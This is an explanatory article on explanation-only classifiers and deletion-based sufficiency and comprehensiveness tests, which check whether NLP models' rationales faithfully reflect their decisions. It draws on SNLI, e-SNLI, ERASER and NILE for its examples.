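# Explanation-only classifiers and sufficiency tests of whether a model's rationales are faithful

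## Rationales, faithfulness and the idea of an explanation-only classifier

A language model that labels a text can also give a reason for the label, called a rationale or an explanation. This reason may or may not reflect how the model arrived at the label. One common check gives the rationale, without the rest of the input, to a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels) and measures how often this "explanation-only classifier" recovers the label. If it does well, researchers call the rationales sufficient, and many treat sufficiency as evidence that the rationales are faithful to the model's decision process.

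One example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 labeled pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* presents one pair as typical. The premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country," the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping," and all five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction.

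Suppose a model also answers "contradiction" and gives the rationale "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake." Most readers would accept that. But for it to be the reason the model chose the label, the model must have used the premise, since only the premise mentions the inspection. The model must also have encoded, in some form, that a person inspecting something isn't asleep. And the label must have depended on this, so that a premise about a man dozing on a bench would have led to a different answer.

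A model could also reach the same label without using the premise. Crowd workers who have to write false captions quickly reuse a few tricks, such as saying that someone is asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that "sleeping" and "nobody" in a hypothesis are strong signs of contradiction, and that a simple classifier could label about two thirds of SNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. Models can still learn such clues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that "nobody is" occurs only in pairs with the contradiction label. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) includes a different pair with the hypothesis "a man is sleeping," where a model of that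 time still answered "contradiction" after the researchers cut the hypothesis to the single word "sleeping." The model still had the premise, so the example does not prove that it ignored the premise. But a model that had learned to react to "sleeping" would answer "contradiction" for nearly any premise, and it could still produce the sentence about the man being awake.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

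Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Many earlier papers had conflated the two. The sentence about the man being awake is equally plausible however the model reached its prediction, but it is faithful only if the model compared the two sentences. A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'" would be a faithful rationale for a model that relies on the shortcut, but few people would find it a good reason.

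Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm of unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them, and that human ratings therefore measure plausibility.

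An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with any prediction. They doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation approximates a process and so loses information about it. They ask instead for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

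The same terms now apply to the explanations that large language models write about their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) restates both definitions for these explanations and argues that the way developers train the models favors plausibility.

### Extractive and free-text rationales

An extractive rationale consists only of words or sentences taken from the input. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets with human-written explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) call these highlights. They trace the idea to earlier work that required the selected text to be short and to suffice for the prediction without the rest of the input. Sufficiency was therefore part of the definition of a rationale before anyone used it to test faithfulness.

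A free-text rationale is a new sentence that may contain words and facts absent from the input. It can state a reasoning step that highlighting leaves to the reader, and it can justify a label that depends on something missing from the text, which can't be highlighted.

Both kinds of rationale appear in e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), an extension of SNLI. Annotators received a premise and hypothesis with their label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. In one record from the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the premise places two young men in a yard and the hypothesis is "they are inside of a house." The label is contradiction, and the annotator highlighted "yard" and "house." A free-text example has a premise about a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman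 standing behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing," the label is neutral, and the explanation reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

Camburu and colleagues asked these annotators for explanations that make sense without the premise and hypothesis, which is also how an explanation-only classifier receives them. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women." Wiegreffe and Marasović caution that this was a data-collection choice, and that a valid free-text explanation need not stand alone.

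CoS-E, short for Common Sense Explanations, came with fewer constraints. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, built it on multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" and the options are "have fun," "tasty" and "indigestion." The correct answer is "have fun," and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Version 1.0 has three options per question and version 1.11 has five. The explanations vary in quality. Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" attached to 529 different questions in version 1.11.

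In both datasets, the annotators knew the correct answer before they wrote their explanations. The explanations record why a person thinks the answer is right, not how a model reached it. A text generator trained on such human explanations learns to write plausible ones, and Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of model as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness.

Researchers still use these pairs on current systems. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) studies language models' explanations of their own answers. Some of its prompts are made of e-SNLI examples, with each judgment placed before its explanation.

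### Pipelines and self-rationalizing models

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses a notation for models that connect an input (I), a rationale (R) and an output (O), which is a label or an answer.

| Model | Receives | Produces | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I→O | the input | the label | ordinary classifier |
| I→R | the input | the rationale | rationale generator, the front half of a pipeline |
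| R→O | the rationale | the label | explanation-only classifier, the back half of a pipeline |
| IR→O | the input and the rationale | the label | comparison model: against R→O it shows what the input adds, against I→O what the rationale adds |
| I→OR | the input | the label and the rationale | self-rationalizing model |

The R→O model sometimes receives more than the rationale. For CoS-E, it also receives the answer options, since it could not choose among them otherwise, but not the question. Given the rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time," for example, it has to pick from "have fun," "tasty" and "indigestion." Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that withholding the question changes the task.

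A pipeline model chains two separately trained models. The first generates a rationale from the input (I→R), and the second predicts the label from the rationale alone (R→O). Some researchers call pipelines faithful by construction because the label can depend only on what is in the rationale. This guarantee fails if the second model also receives the input. Rajani and colleagues' system has this weakness because its second model receives the question along with the generated explanation, and can predict the label without using the explanation.

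Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, object that even a strict pipeline may explain after the fact. During training, the I→R model has to produce the explanation that belongs to the correct label, so it must first work out the label, at least implicitly. Human explanations in e-SNLI also follow different patterns for different labels. "X is another form of Y," for instance, goes with entailment. The R→O model can then identify the label from the pattern and pay no attention to what the explanation claims. (This is one form of label leakage, in which a rationale gives its label away directly.)

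If that happens, the real decision is made inside I→R, where it can't be seen, and the explanation only passes on the result. Part of the guarantee still holds, because the final label does depend on the text of the rationale. But the label need not depend on the rationale's content, and the guarantee never covered how the first model chose the text.

A self-rationalizing model, I→OR, produces the label and rationale together from one set of parameters. A chat model that gives an answer and a reason for it is one example. The design doesn't require the two outputs to share a cause. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a large enough model, trained both to label correctly and to imitate human rationales, could learn to do each well through separate internal mechanisms. If the inspector's rationale came from such a model, "sleeping" might determine the label while a learned pattern of explanation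 produced the rationale. Self-rationalizing models therefore need an outside test, as do pipelines, given Kumar and Talukdar's objection.

### Two procedures with one name

The usual outside test is sufficiency, but researchers use that name for two different procedures.

The original-model test checks whether the model under study still reaches its label when it is given only the rationale. For the pair about the yard, the model would receive little more than "yard" and "house." *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, measures how far the model's probability for its predicted label falls under this test, a quantity called sufficiency (lower is better).

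The new-classifier test trains a fresh R→O model, the explanation-only classifier proper, on many rationales and their labels, then measures its accuracy on held-out rationales. This checks whether the rationales carry enough information about the label for some learner to recover it, and does not involve the model that produced the rationales.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) defined a sufficient rationale as one that predicts the label as well as the full text does, and measured this with a predictor trained on rationales. DeYoung and colleagues cite this definition and say they follow it. But their score, also called sufficiency, is based on the existing model's confidence in its own prediction, and they note that they reuse that model instead of retraining.

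Each choice has a drawback, and Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) describe both for image recognition in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A model trained only on whole images may fail on an image with most of its pixels blanked out, even if the useful pixels remain, because the image is so unlike those it was trained on. Two isolated words are just as unlike the training data of a model trained on sentences. Researchers call these out-of-distribution inputs. Hooker and colleagues therefore retrain the model on the altered images, but they concede that the retrained model is no longer the one whose decisions they wanted to explain. Retraining may also introduce distortions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores from Hooker and colleagues' method.

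The kind of rationale also limits which classifier a test can use. Deleting the rest of the input works for extractive rationales because they are part of the input. Free-text rationales are not, and a model built to compare a premise with a hypothesis has no natural way to take in "Child does not imply daughter" by itself, so tests of free-text rationales have mostly relied on a new classifier. General-purpose language models relax this limit because they accept any text as a prompt.

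The inspector's rationale shows how much the two questions differ. A new classifier trained on similar rationales may well learn that a sentence about someone being awake goes with the label "contradiction." It would learn this equally well whether the original model had compared the premise with the hypothesis or had only reacted to the word "sleeping," because the rationale has the same wording in both cases.

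### Which label counts as recovered

An explanation-only classifier can be used to predict either the correct label or the label that the model under study chose. These differ whenever the model makes a mistake. Suppose the model wrongly labels the swing pair as entailment and explains, "The woman behind the swing is the girl's mother." A reader of that sentence would guess entailment, which counts as a success only if the target is the model's label, since the correct label is neutral. Suppose instead that the model answers "entailment" but writes, "The woman may not be the girl's mother." The reader would then guess neutral, which matches the correct label even though the rationale contradicts the model's answer.

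Only the model's own label is relevant to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels in any evaluation of faithfulness, arguing that wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues nevertheless score their R→O model against the correct label, which suits their question of how well rationales indicate the right answer.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, use the model's own label as the target. A classifier C labels an input x, an explainer E sends a short message about that decision, and a separate model L, the "layperson," predicts the label from the message. The score is the share of inputs for which L(E(x, C(x))) = C(x), whether or not C was right. Treviso and Martins keep the layperson simple because a powerful one might do well even with bad explanations, so explanation-only accuracy depends partly on the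 choice of layperson. For natural language inference, the layperson also receives the full hypothesis, and in SNLI the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label.

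## Deleting parts of the input: how sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues test extractive rationales by running the original model on two reduced inputs. Giving the model only the rationale produces the sufficiency score, and giving it everything except the rationale produces the comprehensiveness score. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, describes both scores as widely adopted, and researchers were still building on them in late 2026.

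### The two scores

Let m(x)_j be the probability that model m assigns to label j on input x, where j is the label the model predicts from the full input. Let r be the rationale, and let x \ r be the input with the rationale deleted. DeYoung and colleagues define:

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure a drop in the same probability. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only the rationale. It should be small if the rationale contains what the model needs, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting the rationale, and higher is better because the drop should be large if the model depended on the deleted text. Neither formula uses the correct label, so the scores apply equally well when the model is wrong.

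Either score can be negative. A negative sufficiency score means that the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full input, which happens when the rest of the text supports a different label. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives the example of a film review in which the model assigns the words "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than it assigns the whole sentence. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident when the rationale was deleted, which is odd if the rationale was the reason for the prediction.

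The whole input scores very well as a rationale on both measures, since keeping it leaves the prediction unchanged and deleting it removes all the evidence. A fair comparison therefore has to use rationales of the same length. Many explanation methods also give every token (a word or piece of a word) an importance score instead of selecting some of them. DeYoung and colleagues use these scores to make rationales of five sizes, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and average the falls in probability over the five. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. The small cutoffs mean little on short texts. The e-SNLI inputs in ERASER average 16 tokens, and at that length the top 1% and the top 5% each contain at most one token, so part of the sufficiency score reflects what the model does with one token or none.

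Papers report sufficiency and comprehensiveness in different directions and on different scales, so anyone comparing their numbers has to check both first. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reverse the sign of sufficiency, defining it as 1 − max(0, m(x)_j − m(r)_j), so that higher is better for both scores. An ERASER sufficiency of 0.02 becomes 0.98, and every negative value becomes 1. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also reverses the sign, then divides each score by that of a random baseline, so that anything above 1 is better than the baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses predicted labels instead of probabilities. A rationale earns a point for sufficiency if it yields the same label by itself, and a point for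 comprehensiveness if deleting it changes the label. With two labels, the predicted label's probability can therefore fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without affecting either score.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It gives "A wonderful film with a superb cast" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the rationale is the word "wonderful." It gives "The film is not bad" a probability of 0.80, and the rationale is "not."

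| Rationale | Full input | Rationale kept | Rationale deleted | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "not" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

In a review that contains both "wonderful" and "superb", the word "wonderful" is sufficient because the model can predict the label from it alone. It is not comprehensive, since deleting it barely changes the prediction while "superb" remains. In "The film is not bad", the word "not" is comprehensive because deleting it leaves "The film is bad", but it is not sufficient because it contains no information about the film on its own.

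The scores for "wonderful" are consistent with several processes. On the full review, the model may have used both words, only "wonderful," or only "superb." A good sufficiency score shows that the rationale could have produced the label by itself, but not whether it did so when the rest of the input was present. The poor comprehensiveness score doesn't show which words the model used either, since a model that used "wonderful" could switch to "superb" once "wonderful" was deleted.

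High comprehensiveness comes closer to showing that the model relied on the rationale, because it means the prediction changes when those words are deleted. But it doesn't show how the words affected the prediction. "Not" mattered because it reversed "bad," and a rationale consisting only of "not" leaves out that relationship.

Even a rationale that passes both tests can be unfaithful. Take the earlier pair about the man inspecting a uniform, and suppose that the model reacts only to the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis. A rationale made of "inspects" and "sleeping" could do well on both scores. When the test keeps only these two words, the model still answers "contradiction" because of "sleeping," and when the test deletes them, the word the model reacts to is gone. Yet the rationale suggests that the model compared the two sentences, which it never did. Neither score penalizes the extra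 word "inspects," except through the limit on length.

Both patterns occur in real data. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment with two insults, only one of which the annotator had highlighted. On their reversed scale, the highlighted insult scored a perfect 1.0 on sufficiency and 0.001 on comprehensiveness. In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. Those two words scored 0.002 on sufficiency and 0.999 on comprehensiveness. A person could tell from the two words alone that the sentences conflict, but the model could not predict it from them.

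### How the model's way of combining evidence limits the scores

Even a perfect explanation can't always get a good score. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with toy models that take four inputs, all switched on. One model adds 0.7 to its output if either of inputs 1 and 2 is on, and 0.3 if either of inputs 3 and 4 is on, so its evidence is redundant, like "wonderful" and "superb." Another model adds the same amounts only if both inputs in a pair are on, like "not" and "bad." For every possible order of the inputs, Edin and colleagues switch them off one at a time and average the fall in output over the four steps.

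In the redundant model, switching off any one input first changes nothing. The best comprehensiveness score that any ranking can reach is therefore 0.6, against 0.925 for the model that needs both inputs. In the model that needs both, the first deletion always breaks a pair. Its sufficiency score can't go below 0.65, while the redundant model can reach 0.325. (There is also a proof that the two scores can rank explanations in opposite orders.)

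Scores also differ between models that simply add up their evidence. Edin and colleagues used the true weights of two such models as the explanations, so both explanations were exactly right. The model that spread its weight over all four inputs scored 0.75 on comprehensiveness and 0.50 on sufficiency, while the model that put most of its weight on one input scored 0.90 and 0.35. An explanation can therefore look better just because the model relies on fewer inputs.

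The limits vary just as much in trained models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest comprehensiveness score any ranking could reach was around 0.3 for one version of the language model RoBERTa and around 0.8 for one version of BERT, another language model. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for that RoBERTa model but poor for that BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models without accounting for these different limits.

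To fix this, they rescale each score relative to the lowest and highest values that any ranking of the input's tokens reaches on the same model. Checking every ranking is feasible only for very short texts, because N tokens have N! rankings. An approximate search took about ten minutes for one 512-token input on BERT. Rescaling often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of explanation methods within one model. The raw scores are therefore safer for comparing two explanations of the same model than for comparing two models.

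### Results for explanation methods and for human rationales

DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of ranking tokens against a random ranking. The table gives the results for LIME, which alters the input many times, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple model to those changes. The classifier was a version of BERT, and the results date from 2019.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random |
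|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| CoS-E | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.213 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Movie reviews | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |

LIME beats the random ranking on both scores in all five datasets, so the scores reflect something about the model. The random ranking is also the baseline needed to interpret the other scores. On e-SNLI, LIME's sufficiency of 0.389 is better than that of random tokens, though it would look bad in isolation. Ranking tokens by the model's attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each token, does worse than LIME, at 0.583. Attention weights were a popular source of explanations at the time.

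LIME also has a built-in advantage, because it ranks tokens by how the prediction changes when the input is altered, which is also what the scores measure. Edin and colleagues mention this among the standing criticisms of deletion tests, which may measure how similar an explanation method is to the test. DeYoung and colleagues computed neither score for pipeline models, which they regard as faithful by construction, so ERASER does not test Kumar and Talukdar's objection.

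Rationales marked by people do not reliably score well. Carton and colleagues computed both scores for human rationales in six datasets, using four kinds of model from logistic regression to RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate overall, yet in five of the six datasets the human rationales had worse sufficiency with it than with logistic regression or random forests (a method that combines many decision trees). Their comprehensiveness was better with RoBERTa, between 0.3 and 0.5.

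The scores measure what one model does, so they aren't at fault when human rationales fail. If anything, that failure counts against the common practice of treating human highlights as the gold standard for a model's rationales. A more worrying problem is that the scores also depend on things unrelated to the rationale. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, annotators highlighted personal attacks, so a harmless comment such as "makes sense. have a good one." has an empty rationale. That empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency on the reversed scale, because the model predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text.

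Carton and colleagues correct for this with what they call the null difference, the fall in probability when the model receives an empty input:

null difference = max(0, m(x)_j − m(empty)_j)

Their normalized sufficiency equals 1 minus the ratio of the fall with the rationale kept to the null difference. Their normalized comprehensiveness is the ratio of the fall with the rationale deleted to the null difference. They limit both scores to between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

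In the "wonderful" example, keeping only that word lowered the predicted probability of a positive review by 0.02. If the model gives an empty review a 0.50 probability of being positive, the null difference is 0.45 and normalized sufficiency is about 0.96. If the model is biased and gives an empty review 0.93, the null difference is only 0.02 and normalized sufficiency is 0, because "wonderful" adds nothing to the model's default prediction. Dividing by such a small null difference also makes the normalized score unstable.

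Normalizing made the rationales for harmless comments appear barely more informative than nothing, as they should. In FEVER, it closed a gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims, which suggests that the model's bias had caused it. Similar gaps remained in the movie reviews and MultiRC. The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had stabilized, so two versions of a model that perform equally well can give the same rationale different scores.

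Carton and colleagues also ran the new-classifier test by training new RoBERTa models on the human rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, these models classified the rationales more accurately than models trained on full texts did, and significantly so in e-SNLI. The rationales therefore contained information about the label that the original model could not use in that form. This means a set of rationales can do well with a new classifier but badly with the model it is supposed to explain.

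Deleting random parts of a rationale and measuring how sufficiency and comprehensiveness change can reveal padding. If sufficiency stays high after many words are deleted, the rationale contains irrelevant or redundant words. Comprehensiveness helps distinguish the two. It drops slowly if the words are irrelevant but quickly if they are redundant, because each word deleted from the rationale returns to the rest of the text and can support the label there. The human rationales for the movie reviews were highly redundant, while the parts of those in e-SNLI and MultiRC depended on one another.

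Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency predicts how much human rationales help a model learn. They trained four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on six datasets, with and without an extra training signal that pushed the model's attention towards tokens people had marked. If a good sufficiency score means a rationale is informative, the signal should help most where the scores are best. Across datasets, they found no significant relation between sufficiency and the benefit of the signal. The clearest sign of one was a correlation of −0.49 for BERT, based on only six datasets.

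Kamp and colleagues expected the models to be right more often on inputs with better sufficiency scores. They found either no relation or the opposite one, with more correct predictions among the 10% of inputs with the worst scores than among the 10% with the best. They conclude that the score measures how much the rest of the input matters, and they rename it "contextual impact."

This result is limited as evidence about faithfulness for two reasons. Rationales may fail to help in training because the model already relies on the marked words, in which case they would be faithful but teach the model nothing new. Kamp and colleagues also measure the probability of the correct label, while DeYoung and colleagues use the predicted label. When a model is wrong, the correct label already has a low probability that can't fall much further, so arithmetic alone produces some link between bad scores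 and correct predictions.

### Inputs unlike anything the model was trained on

All these scores rest on the assumption that a fall in probability reflects lost evidence rather than the model's reaction to an out-of-distribution input. Hooker and colleagues measured how large that reaction can be in image recognition. Their network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% when they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained most of the useful information.

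They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative, and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the worst possible explanation look decent. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features were being deleted.

The problem should affect sufficiency more than comprehensiveness. At ERASER's cutoffs, the sufficiency test removes between 50 and 99% of the tokens, and the comprehensiveness test between 1 and 50%. The results for random rankings on e-SNLI are consistent with this. The probability the model gave its original prediction fell by 0.487 when only random tokens were kept and by 0.081 when random tokens were deleted. Some of that difference reflects lost evidence, however, and we can't separate the two causes using the scores.

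Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this version of the objection is too weak in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For one trained model, they argue, replacing part of the input undoubtedly caused the fall in confidence. Asking what would have happened had the damaged input been familiar means asking about a different model.

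Their own objection starts from the expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a judgment by comparing the model's output for the word with its output for a mask token, a placeholder for missing text. The placeholder never occurred in the training data, so the output for it depends on accidents such as the network's random starting values. The explanation, and any score computed in the same way, then partly reflects those accidents.

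Their objection applies to a single trained model, and it implies that the method of deleting words should matter. Hase and colleagues confirmed this by removing the same random tokens in five ways. Models lost the least accuracy when a mask token replaced the deleted words or when the model's attention skipped them. On one sentiment dataset, setting the deleted tokens' vectors to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than masking did. Kamp and colleagues, by contrast, found similar sufficiency scores whether they removed tokens or masked them.

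### Replies to the objection and their costs

Retraining, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in reply, tests a different model and takes a lot of computation. Their study needed 540 modified image datasets and five new networks for each training set. Retraining also works poorly when the input contains redundant information. If "wonderful" is deleted from every review, a retrained model can learn to use "superb" instead, and the deletion seems to have no effect.

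With this in mind, Madsen, Meade and colleagues adapted retraining to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). They mask the tokens ranked most important, retrain the model, rank the remaining tokens again and repeat, so that "superb" moves up the ranking once "wonderful" is masked. Across eight datasets, they found that the faithfulness of an explanation method depended on both the model and the task.

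Retraining can also give an explanation a better score for reasons other than faithfulness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* blurred maps of pixel importance without using the model, so the blurring could not add information about how the model decides. It still improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Deleting pixels according to the blurred maps removes solid patches, which destroys more of an image than scattered deletions do. Text may not have the same bias.

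Another reply is to train the model on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training example with most of its tokens randomly removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On SNLI, LIME's sufficiency went from 20.0 to 27.1 (in percentage points, lower is better). The sufficiency of Anchors, a method that looks for words that almost always determine the prediction, went from 11.9 to 31.0. Anchors therefore scored better than LIME on the ordinary model but worse on the one trained with incomplete inputs.

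A simple random search makes the same point. Hase and colleagues tried up to about 1,000 random selections of words per input and kept the best. On SNLI this reached an average sufficiency of −1.5 with the ordinary model, and only 15.4 with the specially trained one. An ordinary model, in other words, usually has some small set of words that leaves it as confident as the full input does, and many of those sets work only because the model has never learned how to treat fragments. (Such a search can also inflate scores deliberately.)

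Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, develop this approach further. They mask anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch and leave the other half intact. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on 16 datasets, though it needed roughly twice as much training. They then run a statistical test for whether the masked inputs produce unusual activations in the model's internal layers. The test can detect a problem with the masked inputs but can't rule one out. A larger limitation is that the method works only for models trained in this way, so it can't assess an ordinary model already in use. It also relies on mask tokens, which the models behind most chat systems lack.

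Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the model unchanged and delete parts of tokens instead of whole tokens. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and soft sufficiency keeps each number with a probability equal to the token's importance score. A token with a score of 0.9 therefore keeps about 90% of its numbers. Soft comprehensiveness uses one minus the score, so the same token keeps about 10%. Both metrics take account of how important each token is supposed to be.

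To compare the versions, Zhao and Aletras count how often each gives a real explanation a better score than a random one. Softening raised the rate from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency and from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness. These gains are clear, but the rates are still low, since a coin toss would give 0.5. Ties count as failures, which may partly explain the low rates. Soft deletion also needs an importance score for every token, so it doesn't suit a rationale that only selects words, and it requires access to the model's internal representations. Partly erased tokens may also be unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

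None of these replies addresses models that can answer without the input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, argues that deletion tests are unreliable for large language models because they may answer from what they learned in training instead of from the text. As in the "wonderful" and "superb" case, the model has spare evidence, but here it is stored in the model's parameters. Almost any rationale would then seem sufficient, and none would seem comprehensive, whatever the model had used.

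## Swapping explanations: an experiment in which the sufficiency test misled

Deletion tests remove text and measure how the prediction changes. A swap test instead replaces the explanation with one written for a different input. If the prediction stays the same after the swap, it can't have depended much on the content of the original explanation. In 2020, Kumar and Talukdar ran both kinds of test on the same models and got opposite answers about which models relied on their explanations.

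Their system, NILE (Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations), labels sentence pairs from SNLI. They developed it because they objected that, in a pipeline, a generator trained to explain the correct label has to predict that label before it writes the explanation.

### Three explanations for every pair

An ordinary pipeline, such as the ExplainThenPredict system that Camburu and colleagues built on e-SNLI, generates one explanation and predicts the label from it, whereas NILE generates three. Kumar and Talukdar trained one generator for each label (entailment, contradiction and neutral), using human explanations of that label. Each generator is a copy of GPT-2 medium, a language model with about 345 million parameters, and writes an explanation supporting its label whether or not that label is right. A separate model, the explanation processor (a version of RoBERTa), then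 scores the three labels. NILE predicts the label with the highest score and outputs the explanation written for it.

In one example, the premise has a white dog jumping to catch a toy, the hypothesis is "An animal is jumping to catch an object," and the correct label is entailment. The entailment generator produced "A dog is an animal," the contradiction generator produced "A dog cannot be jumping to catch a toy and object simultaneously," and the neutral generator produced "The object may not be a toy." Generators that have to explain a wrong label often produce false statements. For a premise about a child reaching up to touch a plane's propeller and the hypothesis "A child is playing with a ball," the entailment generator produced "A propeller is a type of ball."

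Kumar and Talukdar tried three designs for the processor. In the Independent design, the processor reads each explanation separately and gives it one score, which should reflect whether the explanation is true. The score of label x is W·F(t_x), where t_x is the explanation of label x, F is the network and W is a set of learned weights. F and W are the same for all three labels.

The Aggregate design computes two scores for each explanation, V₁ for evidence in its favor and V₂ for evidence against it, and combines them:

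entailment = Cmb(V₁(t_entail), V₂(t_contradict))

contradiction = Cmb(V₁(t_contradict), V₂(t_entail))

neutral = V₁(t_neutral)

Cmb is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, a smooth approximation of the maximum. The design counts the absurdity of "A propeller is a type of ball" as evidence for contradiction. It leaves out evidence against a neutral explanation because such evidence would not favor either of the other labels.

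The Append design puts the name of its label before each explanation, joins the three explanations into a single text, and computes all three scores from that text. This lets the processor compare the explanations in any way.

In the NILE-PH variant, the processor receives only the explanations, without the premise and hypothesis. It labeled 84.13% of the SNLI test set correctly with the Independent design, 85.29% with Aggregate and 88.11% with Append. A model that predicts the label directly from the premise and hypothesis reached 91.49%. The explanations therefore carry most of the information needed for the label, though using them alone lowers accuracy by at least three points.

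To recover those points, Kumar and Talukdar also gave the processor the premise and hypothesis. Accuracy rose to about 91%, but the processor could now predict a label without relying on the explanations, which a strict pipeline prevents.

### Reading the label from the wording

Without being asked, the annotators of e-SNLI often wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists these templates and describes them as a natural consequence of the task and of SNLI.

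The templates cover nearly all the explanations. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tried to reverse the meaning of ExplainThenPredict's explanations, either by deleting a "not" or by moving the content into another label's template. They had to discard only 2.6% of the SNLI test set because neither method applied. A classifier can recover many labels from the templates alone, so high explanation-only accuracy on e-SNLI (96.83% for the human explanations in Camburu and colleagues' original study) is weak evidence that the content matters.

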